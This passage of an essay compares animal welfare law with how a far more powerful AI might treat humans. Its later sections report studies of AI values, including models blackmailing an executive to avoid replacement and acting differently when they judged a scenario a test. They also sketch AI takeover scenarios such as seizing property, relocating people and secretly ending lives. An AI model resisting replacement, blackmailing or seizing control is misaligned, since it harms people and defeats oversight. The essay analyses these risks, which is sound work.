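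Garner notes that all societies restrict property rights, so legislators can already limit a farmer's rights over a pig, just as they can stop the owner of a historic building from knocking it down. How strict the limits are depends on the industry's strength, public opinion and ideology. Garner thinks Americans tend to treat animal welfare as a private choice. On this view, a shopper may buy free-range pork but should not stop her neighbour from buying the ordinary kind. He compares this with gun control. Britain outlawed handguns little more than a year after the 1996 Dunblane school shooting, while American politicians have been unwilling to restrict guns.

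The comparison with guns also helps Francione, because if Americans protect animals badly out of a dislike of interfering with property, property is part of the explanation. Garner replies that they would interfere more readily if they cared more about animals. He admits that he can't prove the link between this kind of liberalism and weak laws. American attitudes have also proved less fixed than he suggested, since California's voters later banned the sale of pork from tightly confined sows. But that vote also supports his main point, because the voters did not need to change who owned the pigs.

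### Dogs, pigs, rats and countries

Property status can't explain why the law protects dogs much better than pigs, because people own both. An Iowa farmer who keeps a sow in a crate too narrow for her to turn around can defend this as common farming practice, but a man who kept his dog that way for months would have no such excuse.

Francione can answer that property status lets people decide what each animal is for. Dogs get more protection because their owners mostly want company, but people who want something else from a dog are allowed to treat it differently. A laboratory can legally perform a painful experiment on a beagle that would be a crime if a pet owner did it at home. This is a good answer, but Garner can also explain the difference, because a powerful lobby defends animal research and nobody lobbies for cruelty to pets.

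A wild rat has no owner and less protection than either animal. In most of the United States, a householder may kill one with a glue trap or a poison that takes days to work. This is a problem for the first step of Francione's argument, because the rat's interests are overridden even though nobody has a property right in it. Having no owner doesn't always mean weak protection, however, since nobody owns a wild bald eagle and killing one is a federal crime.

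However, the rat is a poor test of what would happen if animals stopped being legal things. A wild rat can still become property, since under *Pierson v. Post* a person who catches a wild animal generally becomes its owner. Rats also spread disease and eat people's food, which would count against them under any system. The comparison shows that freeing an animal from its owner isn't enough to protect it, but not what would happen if the animal had rights of its own.

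Garner's best evidence comes from comparing Britain with the United States. British ministers used a 1968 farming statute to ban veal crates, sow stalls (narrow crates for pregnant pigs) and tethers. When he wrote, the United States had no federal statute on how farmers keep their animals, and American farmers widely used these crates. Pigs were property in both countries before and after the British bans, so British sows gained room to turn around through a political decision, without becoming legal persons.

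Francione could say, correctly, that a sow still goes to slaughter when she stops producing enough piglets, and that the bans only changed how farmers use her. But being able to turn around matters a great deal to her, and his argument implied that an owner's interest in cheap production would normally outweigh hers.

Poland's 1997 animal protection law provides that animals are not things, but IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional protection of property and dereification of animals* (2024) argues that owners still have the advantage. The Polish constitution protects a person's property right in an animal and contains no clause protecting the animal, so the owner's interests are likely to prevail in a conflict. This supports Francione's view that property rights themselves count in the owner's favor, though it also shows that a legislature can declare that animals are not things and still let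 people own them.

Animals are property in both Britain and the United States, so property status can't explain why the two countries treat sows differently. It might still explain why both let farmers kill pigs for meat despite the pigs' interest in staying alive. Garner accepts that animals can't have full rights while people own them. The comparisons therefore count against Francione's claim that property makes serious welfare reform nearly impossible, but not against his claim that it limits how far reform can go. A fair test of that limit would need a country where animals were no longer property but most people still wanted to eat them, and no such country exists.

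### Keeping ownership but changing its terms

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several alternatives to animals' status as property. The proposals differ most clearly in how they would affect a sow in a narrow crate on an American farm and a healthy dog whose owner no longer wants it.

Richard Cupp, who opposes legal personhood for animals, would change the least. In *Animals as More Than “Mere Things,” But Still Property*, Cupp (2016) wants legislators and judges to describe animals as a special kind of personal property that can feel pain or distress. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 percent of Americans agreed that animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, up from 25 percent in 2008. Many who agreed can't have thought this through, since only about 5 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarians in 2012. Cupp is still worried, because he expects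 people to turn to animal rights if welfare law doesn't improve fairly quickly.

Cupp's most ambitious model statute would require anyone in charge of a vertebrate to take its capacity for pain or distress "appropriately" into account. It has no exemption for farming, so the sow's owner might have to give up the crate. A weaker version states that it creates no new duties, so it would leave the sow in the crate. The dog would gain little from either version, since its owner could still sell it or have it put down. But Cupp suggests that courts should perhaps award owners compensation for their distress when someone harms a pet on purpose.

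The stronger statute might still not protect the sow, because a judge could decide that a farmer who uses a standard crate has behaved "appropriately". That ruling would bring back the exemption that Cupp left out. Cupp also opposes letting anyone sue in an animal's name, so the sow would depend on officials to bring a case.

David Favre, another American law professor, would let her sue. Favre (2010), in *Living Property*, adds a fourth category of property to the usual three of land, movable goods and intellectual property. Living property would for now include only vertebrates, and its members would have eight rights:

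- protection from uses that the law has banned
- protection from harm
- care
- enough space to live in
- an owner who is fit to keep them
- the power to hold property of their own
- the power to make contracts
- the power to sue anyone who injures them

Some of these are less strange than they sound. For example, if a racehorse won $100,000, part of the money would go into a trust for its care.

Favre's proposal would change the sow's life considerably. He thinks that a sow who has never put her snout in the dirt has never fully experienced being a pig, even if scientists can find no sign of stress. A lawyer could sue for the pigs on a particular farm as a group, and a court could order better conditions or give the animals to a new owner without compensating the old one. Favre also considers banning corporations from owning animals, because a global company with a million pigs has no particular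 concern for each one. The dog could sue under its own name. Its owner could still give it away, though the state might block a transfer to someone who couldn't look after it.

But the farmer could still send the sow to slaughter, because Favre's scheme lets an animal challenge its living conditions but not a use that the legislature permits. An abolitionist will say that a right to a comfortable life until slaughter leaves out the animal's most important interest, which is staying alive. Favre answers that good communities can include animals that people own and use. He has helped to raise Icelandic sheep, and he believes that they can satisfy most of their interests inside his fences. That is a reasonable defense of confining sheep, but it doesn't show that killing them is acceptable.

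Favre exposes a weakness in the common abolitionist claim that property can't have rights, since an owned animal can have them under the interest theory of rights. Cupp likes the phrase "living property" but objects to giving animals rights, partly out of concern for humans with severe mental disabilities.

### Neither persons nor property

Writing in *Foundations of Animal Law*, the Polish legal philosopher Tomasz Pietrzykowski (2023) thinks that animals fit neither of the traditional legal categories, things and persons. They are not things, because their lives can go better or worse for them. But the existing kinds of legal person don't suit them either. Human beings are persons because of their dignity, and lawyers associate that status with an ability to bear duties. Companies are persons for the practical reason that it helps people work together. An animal's claim to protection is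 moral, like a human's, and meeting it would often get in the way of people's plans.

Pietrzykowski therefore wants a third category, non-personal subjects of law, an idea he had developed with the zoologist Andrzej Elżanowski. In *Zwierzęta jako nieosobowe podmioty prawa*, Elżanowski and Pietrzykowski (2013) proposed limited legal rights for vertebrates and thought that great apes might, with some limitations, count as persons. In Pietrzykowski's version, a non-personal subject has a single right, to have its vital interests taken into account in decisions that may substantially affect it.

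Officials who write the rules for pig farms would have to consider the sow's interest in moving about, and the dog's owner would have to consider the dog's interest in living before having it put down. Unlike a list such as Favre's, this right would also cover harms that nobody thought to list. But a right to be considered doesn't guarantee a result. Officials could consider the sow's interest carefully and still approve the crate, just as the German ministry that lost the 2010 case on hen cages could have issued the same rules again after proper consultation. Francione would add that the people who weigh an animal's interests will usually want the product made from it.

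Maneesha Deckha, a Canadian law professor, also rejects both traditional categories but proposes a much more radical alternative. She argues that personhood was designed around an independent, rational human adult, so it favours the few animals most like one. In her book *Animals as Legal Beings* (2021), she proposes a status called "beingness", based on the fact that animals have bodies, depend on others and are vulnerable. Afana explains in a review of the book, *Maneesha Deckha, Animals as Legal Beings*, that this status would cover all animals, including insects, but not plants. A legal being could not be property, and the law would forbid trade in animals and animal products.

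The farmer could not then sell the sow, her piglets or their meat, which would put him out of business. Breeders and pet shops could not sell dogs. The dog's owner could presumably go on looking after it, but would no longer own it.

Afana is sympathetic but complains that Deckha says too little about how this would work. Deckha doesn't explain what would happen to animals that people use without trading them. For instance, a family that raised one pig to eat might not break a ban on trade. Deckha also doesn't explain why a legal system built around human interests would adopt such a status. Including insects makes the proposal even harder to apply, because scientists know very little about what most species need, and farmers kill insects in huge numbers to protect crops.

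### Abolishing ownership

Francione proposes that nobody should own animals. He has argued that people should care for the domestic animals that already exist but not breed any more. Farmers would have to stop breeding pigs, and somebody would look after the remaining pigs until they died. Pet dogs could stay in their homes but would not be replaced by new generations.

Many people who agree with everything Francione writes about factory farms will find this hard to accept. A well-kept dog seems to have a good life, and the world would not obviously be better without dogs. Francione can reply that a dog depends on its owner for everything, so its good life lasts only as long as the owner's goodwill. But a law that prevented owners from giving up or killing healthy dogs would address much of this problem without eliminating dogs altogether.

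Even the last dogs left after abolition would need someone to make decisions for them. Cupp raises this difficulty in discussing American cities that call pet owners "guardians". If the word had its full legal meaning, a vet might owe her duty to the dog rather than the person paying, and a guardian might need a court's permission to euthanize a dying dog in pain. Courts handle such questions for children, so the difficulty doesn't rule out abolition, but people would still have power over dogs.

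Cupp's more serious objection concerns poor people. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a charity that donates farm animals found that almost every rural household kept some livestock. A family that lives on what its goats produce can't switch to soya milk from a supermarket. This is a strong argument against abolishing ownership everywhere at once, but a much weaker defence of keeping animals in crates in Iowa, where farmers and their customers have other options.

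### The Basel vote

In February 2022, voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt decided whether to give non-human primates rights in the cantonal constitution. The campaign group Sentience Politics had proposed rights to life and to physical and mental integrity. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Basel (Switzerland) Constitutional Referendum* reports that the canton's government declared the initiative invalid, but that the cantonal constitutional court and the Federal Supreme Court let the vote go ahead.

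The Federal Supreme Court held that cantons may create new fundamental rights, but it called the scope of the proposed rights extremely limited. The official voters' booklet from Kanton Basel-Stadt (2022) explains that they would have applied mainly against the canton and its municipalities, with little or no effect on private laboratories or the zoo. The canton, its university and hospitals, and the municipalities kept no primates, so no primate then living in Basel would have benefited directly. The German broadcaster DW reported that the drug companies Roche and Novartis would have been exempt and were not working with primates anyway.

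TIR (2022), a Swiss foundation for animals in law, supported the primate rights put to the vote and argued that they would still protect primates against the state in future. It also hoped that treating primates as holders of rights instead of resources would influence the rest of the legal system.

The initiative lost by 38,150 votes to 12,895, with 74.7 percent against, according to Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022; kantonale Vorlagen; Validierung* (2022). Swissinfo's *Voters decline to give limited rights to non-human primates* puts turnout at 51 percent. In Sentience's *Cantonal initiative “Basic rights for primates”*, the organisers counted a quarter of the vote as a success and noted that the Social Democrats and the Greens had backed them. They partly blamed the defeat on a national initiative on the same day to ban all experiments on animals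 and humans, which they thought had made voters more critical.

The result fits Garner's account better than Francione's. Most voters in Basel rejected rights for monkeys that would have cost almost nothing. Hardly any owner stood to lose anything, so property rights can't have been much of an obstacle. Californian voters differ from Basel's in many ways, but in 2018 they were willing to pay for pigs to have more room, approving Proposition 12 by a wide margin although it imposed real costs on pig owners.

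## Whether a more powerful intelligence would treat humans as humans treat animals

Monkeys had no say in the Basel vote and could not have known that it took place. For more than 150 years, people have wondered whether humans could end up in a similar position under intelligent machines. Human treatment of animals is the best available evidence of how a much more intelligent species treats less intelligent ones. But humans differ from other animals in ways that might protect them. They can speak and sign contracts, they already own nearly everything, and they are the ones building artificial intelligence (AI).

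### From Butler's letter to Hinton's chicken

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made this comparison in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by The Press of Christchurch in June 1863. He suggested, at least half in jest, that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected this to be fairly pleasant, because he thought people on the whole treated their animals kindly and that eating meat had added more to the animals' happiness than it had taken away. He argued that machines would also have good reason to be kind, since they could not eat people and would need them to build, feed and repair machines. He admitted that machines might eventually reproduce without help, but thought that day was remote.

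Butler ended the letter by calling for a war to the death against every machine. In his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, he again described people who think they will be better off as the machines' domestic animals, but now called this "so dishonourable a future".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected people to create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, just as humans are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Human extinction was possible, but it might not be the most frightening outcome. "Think of the different ways we relate to animals," he wrote. He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, but he imagined minds about as capable as a human's that did nothing but process signals inside a larger system.

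Vinge also paraphrased a rule that he attributed to I. J. Good, the British statistician who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it. He loved the idea, but said most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior would gain by following it.

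Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares humans facing a more powerful intelligence to gorillas facing humans. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans let them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) asks how people can make sure that entities far more powerful than they are never have power over them. The Next Web's review of the book describes his question as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Russell was still using this "gorilla problem" in December 2025, in a podcast interview for The Diary Of A CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

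Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared humans to chickens in *Godfather of AI* (2025), an earlier interview on the same podcast, The Diary Of A CEO. He said that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". The host suggested his French bulldog, who has no idea where he goes in the morning, and Hinton agreed that the gap in intelligence would be like that.

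However, people treat Pablo and the chicken very differently. Pablo's owner would presumably pay a large vet bill to save him, while American law does not even require a slaughterhouse to stun the chicken. Much of the disagreement about how AI would treat humans arises because people have different animals in mind.

### Prediction, possibility and consistency

In his letter, Butler predicts that machines will treat people about as well as people treat horses. Human treatment of animals is a poor basis for this prediction because humans are only one species, and they evolved to eat meat and compete with their neighbours. Nobody knows how much of their behaviour toward animals comes from greater intelligence and how much from other human traits.

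Russell's gorilla example shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will, but a single case doesn't show how likely this is. Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at 10 to 20 percent, though he told The Diary Of A CEO that this was only his gut feeling.

Like Good's rule, a passage in Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* that draws on the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn makes a moral appeal for consistency. When people worry that machines may become more intelligent than they are, they say that the ability to feel is what really matters. But animals can feel too, and people have long used their own superior intelligence to excuse how they treat animals. Someone who wants a more intelligent machine to respect him because he can suffer should not dismiss an animal's suffering because the animal is less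 intelligent than he is.

This appeal would be just as strong if nobody ever built a superhuman AI. By itself, though, it gives an AI no reason to behave well. Even if everyone became vegetarian, an AI whose goals required the land people live on would still have a reason to take it. Human conduct might matter indirectly, because today's AI systems are trained on what people write, including writing about animals.

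### The argument in steps

A more careful version of the comparison makes no forecast. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans know that many animals are sentient, and humans live under the rule of law, but they still own animals and kill them for food.
2. They do this because they are much more powerful than animals, because they gain from it, and because animals can't bargain with them.
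3. Humans could one day stand in the same relation to AI.
4. So neither sentience nor a stable legal order would be enough to secure humans' rights.

The conclusion implies only that humans would need some further protection, not that they will lose their rights. Someone who accepts it can still be optimistic if they think humans have that protection, such as an ability to bargain or a role in designing the AI.

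The first premise is well supported. British legislators, for example, read the evidence that octopuses and crabs are sentient, recognised it in statute and still let people own them, so ignorance can't explain their conduct. "Know" may be too strong for other people, because most shoppers rarely think about hens and some people doubt that fish feel anything. An AI with better information might behave better than they do.

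### Kindness to pets and wildlife

As Butler noticed, people are also very kind to some animals. According to the American Pet Products Association, Americans spend about 150 billion dollars a year on pets. Rangers risk their lives to guard mountain gorillas. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of gorillas grew from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016. These gorillas provide no meat, milk or labour, so a powerful species can evidently look after a weaker one it doesn't need.

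It would be rash to expect the same for humans. People are selective about which animals they love, and they bred dogs over thousands of years to be good company. The United States has roughly 90 million dogs, but it slaughters about a hundred times as many chickens every year. The gorillas also bring in money for Rwanda's government, which charges tourists 1,500 dollars each for an hour with them. Less impressive animals in the same forests attract much less. If an AI's kindness were as selective as ours, its treatment of humans would depend on whether it found them appealing. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, objects that even if it did, humans would still have a master.

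Still, the variation counts against a simple rule that greater power leads to exploitation. Whether a powerful group exploits a weaker one must also depend on what it wants and what the weaker group can do to prevent it.

### Barnett on bargaining

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that animals' inability to communicate largely explains how people treat them. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025) mainly argues that advanced AIs should get legal rights, such as the right to own property, and not just protection from harm. In the comments, a reader doubted that AIs would be kind to humans, given how humans treat weaker people and other species. Barnett replied that the treatment of animals is the wrong comparison.

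Animals can't negotiate, make a promise that anyone can rely on, or take part in a legal system. Humans and AIs will be able to do all of this with each other, and humans already own property and sign contracts. Barnett therefore prefers a comparison with how powerful human groups treat weaker ones. Powerful groups sometimes conquer or enslave weaker ones, but large countries usually trade with small ones instead of invading, and large companies hire low-wage workers instead of enslaving them. He thinks this depends more on good institutions and incentives than on anyone's moral values.

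The reader replied that American slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and could have made agreements with them. But people protect babies and adults with severe cognitive impairments, who can't negotiate. The reader thought that people exploit animals because it benefits them and they can, and justify it afterwards by saying that animals matter less.

Barnett answered that communication makes peaceful trade possible but does not guarantee it. That is reasonable, but it concedes that being able to communicate is not enough. Enslaved people could make and keep promises, and they did bargain with their owners. Some saved for years to buy their freedom, but most courts in the American South would not enforce a master's promise to free a slave, even after he had taken the money.

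In each of Barnett's encouraging examples, the stronger side would also have lost something by using force. A small country can fight back or find allies, a low-wage worker can go to another employer, and women made up half the population and did work that everyone depended on. If humans had no way to make an AI worse off for using force, being able to talk to it might not help them much.

The example of babies is more hopeful. They have no bargaining power and are very expensive, yet most parents would do almost anything for them. If an AI cared about humans in a similar way, it would not matter that humans had nothing to offer it.

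### Grace on trade with ants

People who expect the worst from AI sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that the comparison fails because nobody can explain an offer to an ant, while AIs will be able to explain their offers to humans. In her view, ants could do many useful things for people, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach, chasing off other insects, mending tiny objects, carrying out surveillance, or just agreeing to stay out of kitchens. People would gladly give ants sugar in exchange for some of this, and the ants would be happy to have it.

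She is right that a large difference in ability doesn't by itself remove the gains from trade, but ants that could talk would still have to compete with the alternatives. If a colony would clean a pipe for two dollars' worth of sugar and a tiny robot can do it for one, the colony loses the job. If the colony also offers to stay out of the kitchen for two dollars a year, but a one-dollar tin of poison lasts all year, a householder who doesn't care about ants will buy the poison. Trade protects the weaker side only if it is cheaper than both replacing them and getting rid of them.

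### When labour is worth less than its upkeep

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to think that less capable workers can always find something to sell. A lawyer may type faster than her secretary but still earn more by hiring him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. The principle guarantees that some trade will benefit both sides, but the wage could still be too low to live on.

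Suppose a translator translates a million words a year and spends 15,000 dollars on food, housing and heating. Before AI, clients pay her 50,000 dollars for the year's work. Then an AI can do the same work for 5,000 dollars, and later for 50. No client will pay her more than the AI costs. By the time the AI costs 50 dollars, AI companies are also bidding for the land and electricity she needs, so her living expenses have risen to 20,000 dollars.

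| Cost of having an AI do a year's translation (dollars) | The most she can earn (dollars) | Her upkeep (dollars) | What she must find elsewhere (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 20,000 | 19,950 |

Trade is possible even in the last row. If she does the work for 40 dollars, her client saves ten dollars and she earns 40 instead of nothing. She would still starve if that were her only income, and changing jobs would not help if AI had made all other work just as cheap.

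The example's weak point is its assumption that AI stays cheap. The lawyer hires a secretary because her own hours are limited, and AI would have a similar limit if computer chips stayed scarce. If every chip could earn 30,000 dollars a year designing drugs, nobody would run one for a year to save 5,000 dollars on translation, and human wages would hold up. Wages therefore depend largely on whether companies can build another chip for less than it costs to keep another person. Some customers may also keep paying extra for a human nurse or musician.

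Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but a tractor did it for less than the cost of their feed. Farmers had nothing against horses, but they stopped breeding them and sold many for slaughter. Butler thought people would be to machines what horses were to people, but he did not foresee that people would stop needing horses.

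Horses owned nothing, but a translator might have savings. If she had 500,000 dollars invested at a real return of 4 percent, she would receive 20,000 dollars a year and could pay for her upkeep in the last row without working. Europe's landed aristocrats did roughly this during the Industrial Revolution. They lost most of their power, but many stayed rich, partly by investing in the new industries.

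Few people are in that position. The bank UBS has estimated that the median adult in the world owns less than 10,000 dollars, which would yield less than 400 dollars a year. Most people would therefore depend on taxes paid by richer people. Everyone would also depend on the legal system continuing to recognise humans' property rights after human labour had stopped being worth much.

### Whether an AI would have any use for humans

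The most obvious difference between humans and chickens is that nobody would want to eat humans. Farmers breed chickens by the billion because people like the meat. An AI runs on electricity, so it would have no similar reason to breed people and keep them in sheds, as Butler pointed out in his letter to The Press. It might use them for something else, such as medical experiments, but it could get most things more easily without human bodies. Hinton's comparison with chickens is therefore probably misleading.

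People can harm animals even when they have no use for them. Palm oil companies don't use orangutans, but they clear the forests where orangutans live. In 2018 researchers estimated that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in sixteen years, through hunting as well as forest loss. An AI that wanted more room for solar panels and data centres could similarly displace people without wanting anything from them.

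Orangutans don't own the forest, so a company can clear it without asking them. People do own land, and an AI that respected their titles would have to buy it. That would protect landowners more than tenants. If data centre operators could pay ten times as much for a city block as the people renting flats there, the owner might sell, and the tenants would be legally required to leave.

The second premise therefore needs some revision before it applies to humans. Humans exploit farm animals because they benefit from using them, but they harm wild animals mostly by taking land the animals need. To harm humans in this second way, an AI would need much more power than they have and a goal that competed with theirs, but it would not need to benefit from using them.

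### Values that developers train

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that humans have some influence over what AIs value, whereas gorillas never had a chance to shape how humans felt about them. Russell notes that people have some say over AI, which they would not have over aliens who landed on Earth.

Hinton thinks everything depends on using this influence well. He told The Diary Of A CEO that nobody could stop a superintelligent AI from getting rid of people if it wanted to, so researchers have to make sure it never wants to. The only example he could think of where the less intelligent party is in control is a baby and its mother, because evolution made the baby's crying hard for her to bear. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) shows that he was still pressing the idea at the end of the year. He does not claim to know how to build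 maternal instincts into a machine, and he accepts that it may be impossible.

The comparison with mothers has another weakness. When Hinton's host remarked that not all mothers respond this way, Hinton agreed that bad things then happen. But a neglected baby may have relatives, neighbours or a court to step in, some of them more powerful than the mother. Nobody could step in against a superintelligent AI, except perhaps another AI.

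Researchers have begun to test the values of current AI systems. Most study language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are then trained further in how to respond. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues used three kinds of test.

1. They gave models 1,003 test items about statements that discriminate against animals. The models usually recognised the discrimination but rarely condemned it.
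2. They gave models questionnaires that psychologists had already used on people. The models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did. But when they had to choose whom to save, they picked one human over several animals more often than people did.
3. They asked models to write arguments for harming animals. The models often went along with this for farm animals and refused for others.

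Farmers and pet owners would recognise this pattern, and most welfare laws follow it. This suggests that the models learned the ordinary human view of animals from their training.

The models also showed no preference for the human when the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities. When they described the animal as more capable, the models tended to favour it. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models' choices depended on mental capacity, not species. Readers may find that standard fair when the choice is between a chimpanzee and a man with severe brain damage, but a superhuman AI that applied it would favour itself over ordinary people.

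In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues directly examined AI's own interests. They gave models many pairs of outcomes, asked which was preferable, and looked for a single scale of values that would explain the answers. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's answers that the OpenAI model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. Probably no one at OpenAI intended these preferences.

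There is some reason to doubt these figures. A model that has to choose between two outcomes will pick one even if it has no settled preference, and small changes in wording can change its answers. The researchers also found that training a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly shifted its political preferences, and that the change carried over to new questions. The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides, since training can leave a model with values that nobody chose, but further training can change them.

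A third experiment tested what models do, though still in an invented setting. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, put sixteen models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one test, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him much less often when it wrote that it was probably in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real.

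These models all date from 2025 or earlier and none was superhuman, so they can't show how a far more powerful system would treat people. But they make it hard to assume that an AI will value humans properly just because humans trained it.

### Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

Some people hope that property law could protect humans even among AIs that don't care about them. There would probably be many AIs with different goals, and each would want to keep what it owned. If they let anyone seize human property, each AI might fear that its own would be next, so they would uphold property law for everyone. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He thought people could prosper for a long time if the machines kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein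 have since modelled a related bargain between humans and AIs.

AIs that owned nearly everything might still leave humans' property alone if seizing it risked a conflict among themselves. Suppose AIs own 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth and humans own 1. Seizing the humans' share would give the AIs all 100, but it might also destroy their trust in one another and start a conflict that wipes out half of all wealth, leaving them with 50. If the chance of such a conflict is 2 percent, they can expect to end up with 99 units, the same as they have already. If the chance is any higher, they do better by leaving the humans alone.

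A 2 percent chance is small, which looks encouraging, but the result changes if humans still own a lot. If each side owns 50 units, the AIs can expect to gain from the seizure unless a ruinous conflict is certain. This kind of protection would therefore be weakest early on, while humans still had most to lose, and they would have to rely on the AIs not being strong enough to take their property.

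The calculation also depends on whether taking human property would really frighten the AIs. The history of property law is discouraging, because it shows that the law can be stable among owners while treating other beings as property. Farmers have respected each other's ownership of cattle for centuries. Courts punish cattle thieves, banks lend money against herds, and buyers can check who owns what. None of this protects the cattle, and the law against theft helps ensure that they reach the slaughterhouse their owner has chosen. Farmers don't worry that killing cows will weaken their own right to life, because everyone can tell farmers and cows apart.

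Powerful groups have limited the property rights of other people too. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but could not sell full title to private buyers, because the discovery of the continent had given that title to the European powers. American settlers kept buying and selling land among themselves with good legal security, and did not conclude that their own farms were at risk, even though much of the land had been taken from people who had lived there for generations.

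Probably the best argument for optimism is that humans, unlike cows, would start out as full members of the property system. AIs would have to expel them, which ought to be more alarming than never admitting them. But this argument isn't decisive. Jews in Germany had full property rights until the Nazi government stripped them of their businesses, homes and savings in the 1930s, largely by decree. Meanwhile, German courts went on enforcing ordinary contracts between other Germans, who mostly felt safe.

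AIs could easily draw such a line, because telling humans from computer programs would be much simpler than telling one group of Germans from another.

### What would make humans parties

A person can be a party to property law, rather than property herself, only if courts recognise her as an owner and let her sue. Humans now have this standing, which animals lack almost everywhere. She also needs someone to enforce the court's judgment. Many animals have legal protections that no inspector ever checks, and a human with valid title would be little better off if all the police were machines that ignored her.

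The other parties must also have something to lose by excluding her. Humans could try to arrange this in several ways.

- *They could keep control of something that AIs need*, such as power stations or chip factories. In Butler's letter, people are safe because machines can't reproduce without them. This protection would end once machines could run the factories themselves.
- *They could tie AIs' wealth to their own.* If an AI's savings were shares in companies that humans partly owned, or bonds that human governments had promised to repay, cancelling human claims would damage its savings too. But the AIs could agree among themselves to cancel only the part that humans held.
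- *They could make the line between humans and AIs harder to draw.* If people and AIs owned property jointly under rules that never mentioned the difference, an AI would find it harder to be sure that a seizure would stop at humans.
- *They could train AIs to care about human rights for their own sake*, so that at least some powerful AIs would defend them even at a cost.

Barnett proposes giving AIs property rights. The law now treats AIs as things that companies own, which he compares to slavery. He argues, as part of his case, that an AI that can earn and keep money under human law has less reason to overthrow that law. That may be true while human institutions are strong enough to make rebellion risky. It is less clear why an AI much stronger than those institutions would still need the humans in them, since it could keep property law and exclude humans from it.

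## What humans would have under welfare protection without rights

A dominant AI that took over humans' property might still treat people kindly. Suppose it kept everyone healthy, fed and housed, and adopted a welfare code that forbade causing humans unnecessary suffering, but decided for itself which suffering was necessary. Humans would then have roughly the protection that the law now gives animals.

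### A welfare code for humans

A town of 40,000 people might stand on a river that the AI wants for cooling its computers. The AI might have nothing against the townspeople and still plan to move them to tower blocks two hundred miles away, where they would have excellent doctors but much less room.

Under the unnecessary suffering test, the AI needs an acceptable purpose. English judges assumed that people may raise cattle for beef, and the AI would likewise assume that it may run computers. The townspeople could object that the AI could use another river for slightly more money. Lord Coleridge, who refused to treat profit as necessity in *Ford v. Wiley*, would probably have agreed with them. But the AI could use the reasoning of the Irish judge who defended dehorning and say that its purpose was to compute as cheaply as possible, which would require the move.

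The code might not cover everyone in the town. The US Animal Welfare Act leaves laboratory mice out of its definition of "animal", and an AI could similarly define "human" to leave out anyone born in the hospitals where it tests drugs. If there were many AIs, the code could also exempt any practice common among them, as many American states exempt common farming practices. Moving people off rivers would then become lawful once enough AIs did it.

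Humans would be better than animals at complaining because they can explain what hurts and when it started, but a court must also be willing to hear them. Marc Jurnove could sue over the treatment of Barney, a lonely chimpanzee, only because seeing it had spoiled his own visits to the zoo. Under the same rule, if a woman in the town were evicted, she could not sue, but an AI that had enjoyed watching her go fishing could sue over losing that enjoyment.

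Welfare laws generally let an owner kill a healthy animal painlessly. If the human code copied them, the AI could end people's lives at seventy, when their medical care became expensive, as long as they died in their sleep. Humans would have some extra protection because those who knew about the policy would dread it for years, and the AI would have to count that dread as suffering. But the AI could prevent the dread by keeping the policy secret. German law, which requires a reasonable ground even for painless killing, would be a better model, though the AI would still decide which grounds were reasonable.

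Owners also control which animals breed. Vets sterilise millions of cats, and most people consider this responsible. An AI could put a contraceptive in the water and let the human population fall from eight billion to ten million in about a century, while keeping everyone alive and healthy. Many people would be miserable about having no children. The AI could judge this misery necessary, or breed later generations to want children less.

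The code would still be worth having. It would forbid deliberate neglect and torture for amusement, and it would guarantee better food and medical care than hundreds of millions of people have now. Humans could ask the AI to improve the code but could not force it to.

### Sparrow on living as a pet

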